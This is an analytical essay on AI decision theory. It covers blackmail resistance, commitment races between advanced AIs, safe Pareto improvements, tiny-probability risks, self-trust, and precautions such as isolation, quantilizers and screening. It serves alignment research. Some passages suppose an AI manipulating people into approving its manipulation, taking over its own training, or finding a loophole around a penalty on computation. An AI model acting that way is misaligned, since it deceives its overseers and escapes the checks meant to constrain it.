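A causalist refuses to pay because the payment can't affect the termites. An agent who follows functional decision theory refuses because her policy affects only the conditions under which the letter comes. The two agents act differently when the blackmailer can carry out the threat. Paying does stop the virus, so the causalist pays in that case and the other agent still refuses. Refusing to pay in the termite case is therefore weak evidence that an agent can resist a real threat.

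### Where refusal may fail

To deter a threat, an agent must already be predictably unwilling to give in when the threatener decides whether to make it. An agent with limited computing power may not manage this, because it may model a distant superintelligence in detail before considering how to respond. A threatener that can predict only the early part of this reasoning will conclude that the agent might still give in. Demski's version of policy selection can help only if the agent understands the problem by the end of its short first run. According to LessWrong's article, nobody has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, but nobody has shown that any logical decision theory gives in to blackmail either.

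Refusal also deters only threateners who respond to it. Suppose a share f of possible threateners will harm refusers regardless, perhaps because they committed to it before considering whom they would meet. If every threatener would target a victim who gives in, then with the earlier figures that victim loses 5, while one who refuses loses 100f on average. Refusal is better only if f is below 5%. If the punishment is a loss of a million instead of 100, f has to be below five in a million. Nobody can estimate f for distant superintelligences, though it should fall if refusal is common, since committing to punish refusers is then a bad bet.

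An agent that refuses threats must also recognise them. Parfit called "I will do X unless you do Y" a threat if doing X would be worse for both people, and a warning if it would be worse only for the listener. A supplier who says that deliveries will stop unless the price rises is therefore making a threat if stopping would hurt both firms, though most people would call it bargaining. An agent that refuses everything this definition covers will miss many worthwhile agreements. Two agents that define threats differently may each believe that the other is blackmailing it.

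### Racing to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo describes how such a disagreement could end in war. Two advanced AIs think about game theory and then alter themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

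Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of a resource, one of them can use at most 50, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives about 33 to the AI with the limit and 67 to the other. Both rules are reasonable standards of fairness, but if each AI has bound itself to the rule that favours it, they will be in conflict over 17 units.

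Kokotajlo explains why they would commit so early by describing agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options arose. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters more. Whichever agent commits first can therefore dictate terms to the others. Each gains by committing early, even though all of them would do better if everyone learned more first.

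"First" here refers to the order of reasoning and has little to do with when the agents run. Each agent learns about the others by thinking, and gives way to any commitments it knows about when it chooses. Suppose an AI running in 2030 thinks for a month and works out that another AI, running in 2130, will commit after one second of thought. The 2030 AI will give way, because the other AI moved first in this sense: it committed before considering what anyone else would do.

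The game of chicken shows what thinking can cost. Two drivers head towards each other. A driver who keeps going while the other swerves gets 1, a driver who swerves gets −1, and each gets −10 if they crash. If the other driver will swerve with a fixed probability p, a driver who blindly commits to keep going can expect

p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

Suppose the other driver swerves with probability p. A driver who finds out what the other will do before choosing gets 1 if the other swerves and −1 if not, an average of 2p − 1. This is never less than the average from committing blindly, 11p − 10, as follows from Good's theorem. At p = 0.9, looking first averages 0.8 and committing blindly averages −0.1.

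But the other driver may be able to predict that this one will look first and avoid a crash. The other driver will then keep going, and the careful driver gets −1. The alternative to blind commitment is now yielding, so commitment is better if

11p − 10 > −1, or p > 9/11,

where p is the chance that the other driver yields to a committed opponent. Two drivers who both put this chance at 90% will both commit, because each expects −0.1 instead of −1. They crash, and both get −10.

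A player in a game of Chicken can lose bargaining power without observing the opponent. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto points out that even a rough guess about what the opponent will do, or some elementary reasoning about incentives, can give a player information that leads it to back down. If the opponent can foresee this, the player would have done better not to think about the opponent's choice. A player who notices this danger may stop thinking and commit immediately.

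### Whether capable agents would race

One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people can't bind themselves at will, whereas an AI might only have to edit its code. Another objection is that a commitment works only if the other side learns of it, so a driver in a game of chicken could defeat the other driver's commitment by refusing to look. Kokotajlo answers that refusing to look is rather like a commitment, because the driver then acts on existing beliefs whatever the other side does.

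Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents that act like idiots when an opponent appears to be committed. He illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which two players divide $10 and both get nothing if they disagree. He considers $5 each fair. If the other player demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the other player expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for a fair share. Committing to the demand earlier makes no difference. Against an opponent who never backs down, Yudkowsky gets about $3.33 on average with this policy, less than the $4 he would get by always agreeing.

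A commenter on Soto's essay proposed designing agents for which no information is hazardous, and worked out a similar approach to chicken. The agent first suggests a coin toss to decide who swerves, which is worth 0 to each driver on average. If it discovers that the opponent has committed to keep going, it keeps going too with a probability slightly above 1/11. The opponent then averages just below 0 and gains nothing by committing, so the agent can safely think about the opponent for as long as it likes. Against an opponent who commits anyway, the agent averages about −1.8, compared with −1 for swerving.

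Soto objects that the opponent can use the same method, punishing anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from its own. Both policies work well against opponents who adapt and badly against each other. Soto also thinks an agent can make all information harmless only by being completely updateless, which would leave it stuck with its initial beliefs.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that agents are not under time pressure, because neither of the deadlines for settling their commitments is urgent. An agent has to settle them before it learns the other players' commitments by simulating those players, and before its own deliberations become too long for anyone else to simulate. The argument is reasonable if the agent can tell which thoughts would reveal the others' commitments, but Soto argued that quite general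 reasoning may already reveal them.

Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that agents worth calling rational would probably cope, but he wasn't confident that the first very advanced AIs would be like that, because their designers might just use a standard decision theory. Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory, because nobody knew how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general rule. Soto doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. Improving a Go program makes it better at beating humans but not at beating copies of itself, and bargaining with equally capable agents may be more like playing a copy.

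### Making commitments less dangerous

Other proposals accept that agents will commit early and try to limit the damage. A protocol called Boomerang requires a fixed delay, say one minute, before any commitment becomes binding. A shared system, such as a blockchain, records when each commitment arrives, and the agent that made it can withdraw it during the delay. Only an agent that committed later may make its final decision depend on what an earlier one decides. Suppose two drivers on a collision course both commit to keep going, one a second after the other. The later driver can file the decision "withdraw mine unless the other driver withdraws" and avoid the crash. The system keeps these decisions secret until the delay is over so that neither driver can use them to pressure the other.

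Boomerang works only if agents make their commitments through the shared system, and a ruthless agent could make them elsewhere. It also can't help with acausal blackmail, because the agents involved have no contact and so share no clock or record.

Open-minded updatelessness aims to make early commitments less foolish. An open-minded agent keeps to its original policy until it discovers a possibility it had never considered, then revises its early beliefs to include it and chooses a policy again. Soto sees this as a way to find partial commitments that look safe, which leaves his trade-off between learning and bargaining power in place. A defender replied that an agent would stop being open-minded if it knew a specific reason why others would punish it for being so.

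*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, April 2026) sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans to study a different remedy. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair. For example, two AIs might bargain exactly as before but agree that, if they reach deadlock, they will simulate a war and abide by the result. Another example is a surrogate goal, where an agent builds a successor that also cares about something unimportant, such as the survival of a particular worthless object. The successor gives in to threats against the object as readily as to threats against its real goals. If threatening the object is slightly easier, a blackmailer will do that instead, and carrying out the threat will destroy only the object.

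In chicken, the drivers could agree that if neither swerves, both will stop and take a penalty of 2. Two overconfident drivers then lose 2 instead of 10. But if drivers consider the smaller penalty when deciding whether to commit, committing is better than yielding whenever the other driver has more than a 1/3 chance of yielding, so many more drivers will commit. DiGiovanni compares this problem to moral hazard, in which people with insurance take more risks. One possible safeguard is participation independence, which requires each agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other had refused to take part.

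Agents may still decline an arrangement that would benefit them all because they fear the others will bargain harder or insist on a different version. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that agents will want to take part if, among other conditions, they commit independently of one another and can verify how the others would have responded to different commitments. These conditions are hard to meet for agents in direct contact, and much harder for agents that can only imagine each other. One goal of the agenda is to relax them.

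DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early AIs or their developers might rule them out by accident. For example, if developers strictly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, it can't adopt a surrogate goal after a war between AIs has killed everyone who could approve. The Center plans to test whether current models endorse rash commitments, and to explain to AI companies how to keep these improvements possible without giving up much. It also wants to have AI systems do some of the research, though DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

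These arrangements make a failed threat less destructive, but they are designed to leave each side's demands and concessions unchanged. A victim who would have given in to acausal blackmail still gives in, and would still have been better off never thinking about the blackmailer.

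## When the expected value of more computation is negative

The claim that more computation can have negative value may be about running a particular program, using more computing power, or merely owning more of it. The clearest cases involve particular programs. For example, computing a digit of pi before a counterfactual mugging is worth minus $450.

Whether using more computing power is harmful depends on what the agent does with it. In the model of search size, increasing the number of candidates from 4,200 to 100,000 lowers the value of using the winner from 3.2 to −5. Repeating a primality test to catch mistakes also takes more computing power but does no such harm. A further increase can even undo the harm of an earlier one. One of the imagined predictors fell under the influence of simulators when it gained computing power, then escaped when it gained enough to run the program for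 the real universe.

### Owning computing power without using it

Any program that runs on a small computer also runs on a larger one, whose owner can leave the extra power idle. If W(c) is the highest expected utility of any program that needs at most c steps, W therefore never falls as c rises. The argument assumes that nobody else responds to the size of the computer and that the owner chooses the best program.

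Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, describe a game in which a player is given a number and can answer "prime", "not prime" or "pass". A correct answer pays $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing pays $1. If testing the number costs more than $1, the player should pass, because even a correct answer would then net less than $1. Owning a computer that could run the test doesn't reduce the $1 the player gets for passing.

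Their analysis of the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how having more computation available can hurt. In each round, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and −3 each if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets −5. Both know how many rounds there will be. Betrayal in the last round can't provoke retaliation, so both will betray then. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If computation is free, the only equilibrium is for both to betray in every round.

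Halpern and Pass then subtract a penalty for memory use from each player's payoff. A player needs memory to count the rounds and betray at the right moment. Suppose there are 100 rounds, each worth 5% less than the one before. Betraying in the last round then adds only about 0.012 to a player's payoff. If the penalty for the memory needed to count is larger than that, both players can do best by cooperating first and then copying each other's previous move, which gives each of them about 60 in total. Without the penalty, each loses about 60. A player could privately resolve not to count, but the other would have no reason to believe it.

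The agent that can simulate its predictor similarly loses the million because the predictor knows what the agent can compute. An agent might avoid such losses by visibly giving somebody else control over the extra computing power.

The owner's weakness of will can also make a computer harmful. Suppose safe programs bring in 10, but there is a 1% chance that the owner will one day give in and run a program it now considers dangerous, losing 2,000. The expected loss is 20, so the computer is worth −10. Ulysses solved a similar problem by having himself tied to the mast, where he could hear the sirens but couldn't steer. An agent could likewise keep the computer and let someone else veto particular runs.

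An agent that misjudges a hazard is harder to protect. It expects to benefit from the computer, even though the computer harms it on average, so it will run the dangerous program and would see no reason to give up the computer or the power to decide.

### Breaking even when the probability is tiny

Suppose a program brings a gain g and has probability p of causing a loss L. It is worth running if

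g > pL, or equivalently p < g/L.

Let the gain be $1 million and the loss $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. The agent breaks even if the chance of disaster is one in 100 million.

| Chance of disaster | Expected loss | Value of running the program |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| One in 100 million | $1 million | 0 |
| One in 10 million | $10 million | −$9 million |
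| One in a million | $100 million | −$99 million |

The decision whether to run more computation depends on distinctions that nobody can draw from experience. Investigators could count incidents in tests of hacking skills, but no such counts exist for malign priors or acausal blackmail.

Theory often can't supply the number either. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk that exists if the argument behind the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

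P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

They imagine a report that puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the disaster happens if the argument is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million. That moves the program from the top row of the table to the bottom.

The chance that the report is wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator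 near Geneva, might cause a catastrophe. A physicist had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but if there is one chance in 100 that the safety assessment is wrong, that figure has almost no effect on the total probability of a catastrophe.

A second, independent argument greatly reduces the risk. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the total risk falls to about two in a billion, and the program is again worth running. Two arguments that rely on the same theory of how searches behave would not be independent.

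Philosophers disagree about whether such small probabilities should decide anything. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years with a 99.9% chance of working, then for one for 100 years with a 99.8% chance, and so on. Each exchange seems worth making, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

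Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three awkward features. Timid theories imply that sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, is worth a slight fall in its probability. Reckless theories imply that a guaranteed prize is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a large enough one. The remaining theories imply that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

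The same problem arises for losses. An agent could start with a tiny chance of vast suffering and repeatedly exchange it for a tenth of the suffering at a slightly higher probability. Each exchange looks like an improvement, but the agent ends up certain to suffer. Someone who accepts the whole series would give up any benefit of a computation to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently terrible hazard. Beckstead and Thomas call this attitude negative recklessness, although a computer's owner who held it would look extremely cautious. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, uses the term "fanaticism" for giving tiny chances of extreme outcomes this much influence.

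The case for letting tiny probabilities decide is that the alternatives are also strange. The most natural alternative is to limit how bad an outcome can be, but then additional years of suffering would eventually count for less, and Beckstead and Thomas doubt that they do. They also show that the choices of a timid agent, one with such a limit, can depend on how many people live in distant galaxies that it can't affect, because what happens there changes how close the total is to the limit.

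Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people who pursue tiny chances of huge prizes will very probably end up needlessly poor. Monton would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that an agent following this rule doesn't care whether it takes a small risk or a much smaller one. The rule also fails when risks add up. An agent that ignores any probability below one in a million could run ten million programs, each with a one in ten million chance of causing a disaster, and ignore the danger every time, even though the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

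Not running a program also carries a tiny risk, because its answer might have prevented a disaster. If that chance is p′ and the two disasters are equally bad, the choice depends on whether p is larger than p′, and there may be no evidence either way. The same reply worked against Roko's argument. It is weaker when there is a specific reason to expect harm, such as when a search selects for programs that wrongly pass its tests. So it seems sensible to count a small probability when a track record or a well-understood mechanism supports it, and to add up such risks over all the runs an agent plans. A possibility whose opposite is equally plausible deserves much less weight.

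### Whether to trust a later self

Good's theorem also requires the agent to expect its later beliefs to be better guides than its present ones. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) restates the theorem as the result that a Bayesian agent trusts a better-informed version of itself. Skyrms's condition M has the same form as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, under which an agent should have credence x in a claim on the supposition that it will later have credence x in it.

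Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, derives this from the more general principle that an agent's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions the agent may come to hold. Suppose that one evening a weather forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain, but the forecasting rules will lower it below 20% by morning whatever the overnight data show. The evening forecast is clearly defective.

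Ulysses seems to be a counterexample to the principle, because he expects the song to change his mind and rightly refuses to change it now. Van Fraassen's first reply appeals to integrity. Suppose a scientist discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism and that they will have the deficiency for the next five years. They should commit to changing their mind only for good reasons, and discount any unexplained sympathy for materialism, rather than announce that they will become a materialist. Van Fraassen's second reply is that if the deficiency were too severe for them to do this, whatever they then said would not express a genuine opinion, so the principle wouldn't apply.

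These replies preserve the principle but don't help an agent decide whether to run a risky program. If the program might damage the agent's judgement, the agent first has to work out whether its later beliefs will count as opinions. *Superconditioning* (2024) notes that philosophers often restrict reflection to cases where the agent gains information, because forgetting, manipulation and misinformation also change beliefs.

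*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that an agent could expect its credence to stay the same on average and still think its later beliefs will be badly wrong. Skyrms's prisoner, for example, expects to become certain of "prime" half the time, but only when it is false. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves a stronger form of self-trust for its algorithm. Roughly, if the algorithm supposes that it will later give a claim a probability above 70%, it already gives the claim at least about 70% on that supposition. The proof assumes the algorithm runs undisturbed, so it doesn't cover a later state that a hostile program has altered.

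Van Fraassen's reflection principle is too demanding for some purposes. Suppose an agent thinks that a and b are equally likely. After a computation, it will be 90% sure of a if a is true and 80% sure of b if b is true, but it won't be certain that it reasoned correctly. It should let its later self decide, because that self will be closer to the truth either way. Yet the agent violates the principle, because if it supposes now that it will later be 90% sure of a, it can infer that a is certainly true.

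*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) replaces reflection with a condition called Value, under which the agent expects to do at least as well on any decision by using the other party's opinions as by using its own. The paper proves that Value is equivalent to requiring that, on the supposition that the other party's estimate of a quantity is at least t, the agent's own estimate is also at least t. Value can also apply to one subject at a time. For example, people may trust a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. An agent might therefore trust what a program prints about prime numbers and still ignore its advice about network access.

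Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* (November 2025) asks what should earn that trust. Demski imagines an AI that fully endorses whatever it will later believe. If it expects people to train it to think that it should have shut down, it will shut down now. But it could also manipulate people into approving of the manipulation, or take over its own training and conclude that it was right to do so. Demski therefore proposes that an AI should endorse its later beliefs only if it reached them legitimately, which roughly means by sound reasoning and without manipulation. Such an AI wouldn't endorse the conclusions it expects to reach after deceiving people, so it would have less reason to deceive them.

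Demski lists dozens of possible signs of legitimacy, such as valid logic, credible assumptions and several independent arguments for the same conclusion. There may be no simple theory behind them, so people and AI systems would have to improve their understanding of legitimacy together. Demski hopes that a roughly legitimate system would tend to correct its remaining errors, but concedes that a system could rule out many ways of manipulating people, miss a few, and still be catastrophic.

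One commenter suggested that reasoning becomes more legitimate as there is more of it, which the hazards of computation call into doubt. Another replied that logical reasoning can itself be malign. By reasoning, an agent can work out what hostile agents would do and which arguments they would use to persuade, or establish what it will decide before it has decided. The second commenter would let one part of an agent consider such ideas but keep them away from other parts that they might influence badly.

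An agent can simulate its predictor, or prove that crossing a bridge leads to an explosion, without making any mistake in its reasoning. This is a serious objection to relying on soundness alone, since it means Demski's test can miss knowledge hazards. The test is better suited to output hazards, where somebody has tampered with the reasoning or aimed it at a particular conclusion.

### What precautions cost

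Isolation protects against process hazards that must escape to do harm, but not against suffering inside the program or a hostile answer. The agent can also limit how much information the answer contains. For example, it could draw up 16 acceptable plans and let the search output only the four bits needed to pick one. A hostile program could then do no worse than pick the worst of the 16, but the search could not suggest a better plan that isn't on the list. This restriction loses nothing when the question is whether a number is prime, because one bit is enough to answer it, but a rocket design can't be expressed in a few bits.

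The commenter's proposal to separate an agent's parts can also prevent some knowledge hazards, because the part that makes the decision never learns the harmful fact. But that part won't learn useful facts from the same source either. Separation also doesn't help when others react simply because the agent has done the calculation, as in Bostrom's example of the state that threatens a crisis.

Limiting a search reduces the chance of selecting a hostile optimizer or a plan that fools its evaluator. The agent can examine fewer candidates, or it can use what Jessica Taylor calls a quantilizer, which chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of the options instead of taking the top one. In the model of search size, the winner out of a million candidates has a 63% chance of being hostile. If the agent picks at random from the top 1%, that chance falls to about one in 10,000, because only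 about one of the 10,000 candidates in that group is hostile. The drawback is that an honest choice is worth about 2.4 on average, compared with 6 for an honest winner. Demski similarly suggests quantilizing what people endorse, because the option they would endorse most strongly probably exploits some flaw in their judgement.

Taking the best of only 100 candidates carries the same one-in-10,000 risk, and an honest winner is worth 2. The quantilizer does slightly better here, but if examining candidates means running them, it runs a million, including any that suffer or do damage while running. Examining fewer candidates therefore also protects against process hazards. Neither method helps with knowledge hazards, because these can arise without a search, as with a program that prints a digit of pi.

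*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* proposes limiting an agent's searches by attaching a penalty to thinking. Its example is a machine that sells tickets with random values between 0 and 1, where the player can cash in only the best one. If the best ticket so far is worth x, the next will improve on it by (1 − x)²/2 on average. A player who pays c per ticket should therefore stop once x is above 1 − √(2c). This threshold is 0.8 at a price of 0.02 and 0.6 at a price of 0.08. If tickets are free, the player never has a reason to stop.

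An agent might avoid a penalty on computation by getting another computer to think for it. The essay expresses the hope that an agent under the penalty will settle for the first good enough action and so be less likely to find this loophole. But once the agent finds it, the penalty no longer restrains it. If the agent has a 1% chance of finding the loophole at each step, it will probably do so within 100 steps. A penalty on all computation would also push the agent towards plans that are simple to carry out, even when a complicated one would be better.

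Some precautions limit what the agent thinks about. Arbital's proposed ban on thinking about distant superintelligences addresses acausal threats, the influence of imagined simulators and the danger of modelling a hostile mind in detail. An AI that manages a warehouse would lose almost nothing under the ban, but a scientific AI might have to give up questions about alien life, and perhaps any argument that involves the subject. An agent that reliably refuses threats benefits less from the ban but still loses the information. The ban also doesn't protect against a hostile program found while searching for a better warehouse layout, or a harmful fact in a permitted subject.

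Screening programs before running them can prevent process hazards that isolation can't, such as creating a suffering mind. It can also remove some hostile candidates. Suppose a screen lets through 70% of harmless programs but only 1% of hostile ones. In the model of search size, the share of hostile candidates falls from one in a million to one in 70 million. The agent can then examine about 290,000 programs that pass, and the best result is worth about 5.0, compared with 3.2 without the screen.

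That calculation assumes that the screen rejects harmless programs at random, so the agent can replace them by generating more. A test for personhood would probably reject the most detailed models of people, which are also the most accurate, and the agent would lose their information. The 1% figure may also be too optimistic, since designers would have to estimate it from hostile programs they already knew how to recognise. And a screen for minds and hostile aims will pass a short program that gives a true answer, even if that answer weakens its owner's bargaining position.

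### Judging safety is also a computation

Each of these precautions requires a judgement, and the computation needed to make it may also be hazardous. In the example with the $100 trillion loss, suppose the chance of disaster is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in a million. Running the program without knowing which has an expected value of about −$49 million, so the agent should decline. A perfect check would be worth $450,000 on average, because the agent could then run the program only in the safer case. But if the check could cause the same disaster, it is worth making only if that risk is below about one in 220 million.

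The agent might then want to check whether the check itself is safe. If each check carries a thousandth of the risk of whatever it examines, even an endless series of checks increases the original risk by only about 0.1%, so the agent can stop early without worrying much about the checks it skipped. But if the only way to judge a program is to run a faithful copy of it, the check is as dangerous as the program, and the agent gains nothing by checking.

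Ord and colleagues acknowledge that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is flawed, since that would take a further argument. They accept the remaining risk if a rough estimate suggests it is low enough for the stakes. Halpern and Pass avoid the regress by not reducing players' utility for the work of finding the best program. They consider this appropriate when players have enough experience to know how the programs behave. This condition holds for a primality test, but not for a new kind of search through programs nobody has seen.

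A judgement that takes little computation can end the regress if it relies on features that are visible without running the program. An agent can usually tell how many candidates a search will examine, whether they are routes or programs, and whether the computer has a network connection. It doesn't need a theory of minds to approve a search for the shortest route through a fixed road map. The judgement can also be rough if the estimated risk is far from the break-even point. When the estimate is a thousand times lower than that point, an error of a factor of ten doesn't change the decision.

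An agent can also keep its checks simple by approving only familiar kinds of program and declining the rest, though it will then miss many useful results. This policy works best when declining is safe and the candidates haven't been selected for looking harmless, as Ofria's digital organisms were.

Judgements made with little computation are least reliable for knowledge hazards. An agent may need a rough idea of an answer to decide whether it is dangerous to know, and in policy selection and commitment races even a rough idea can be dangerous. Declining to think further isn't necessarily safe either, because the agent may then commit itself to a bad policy.
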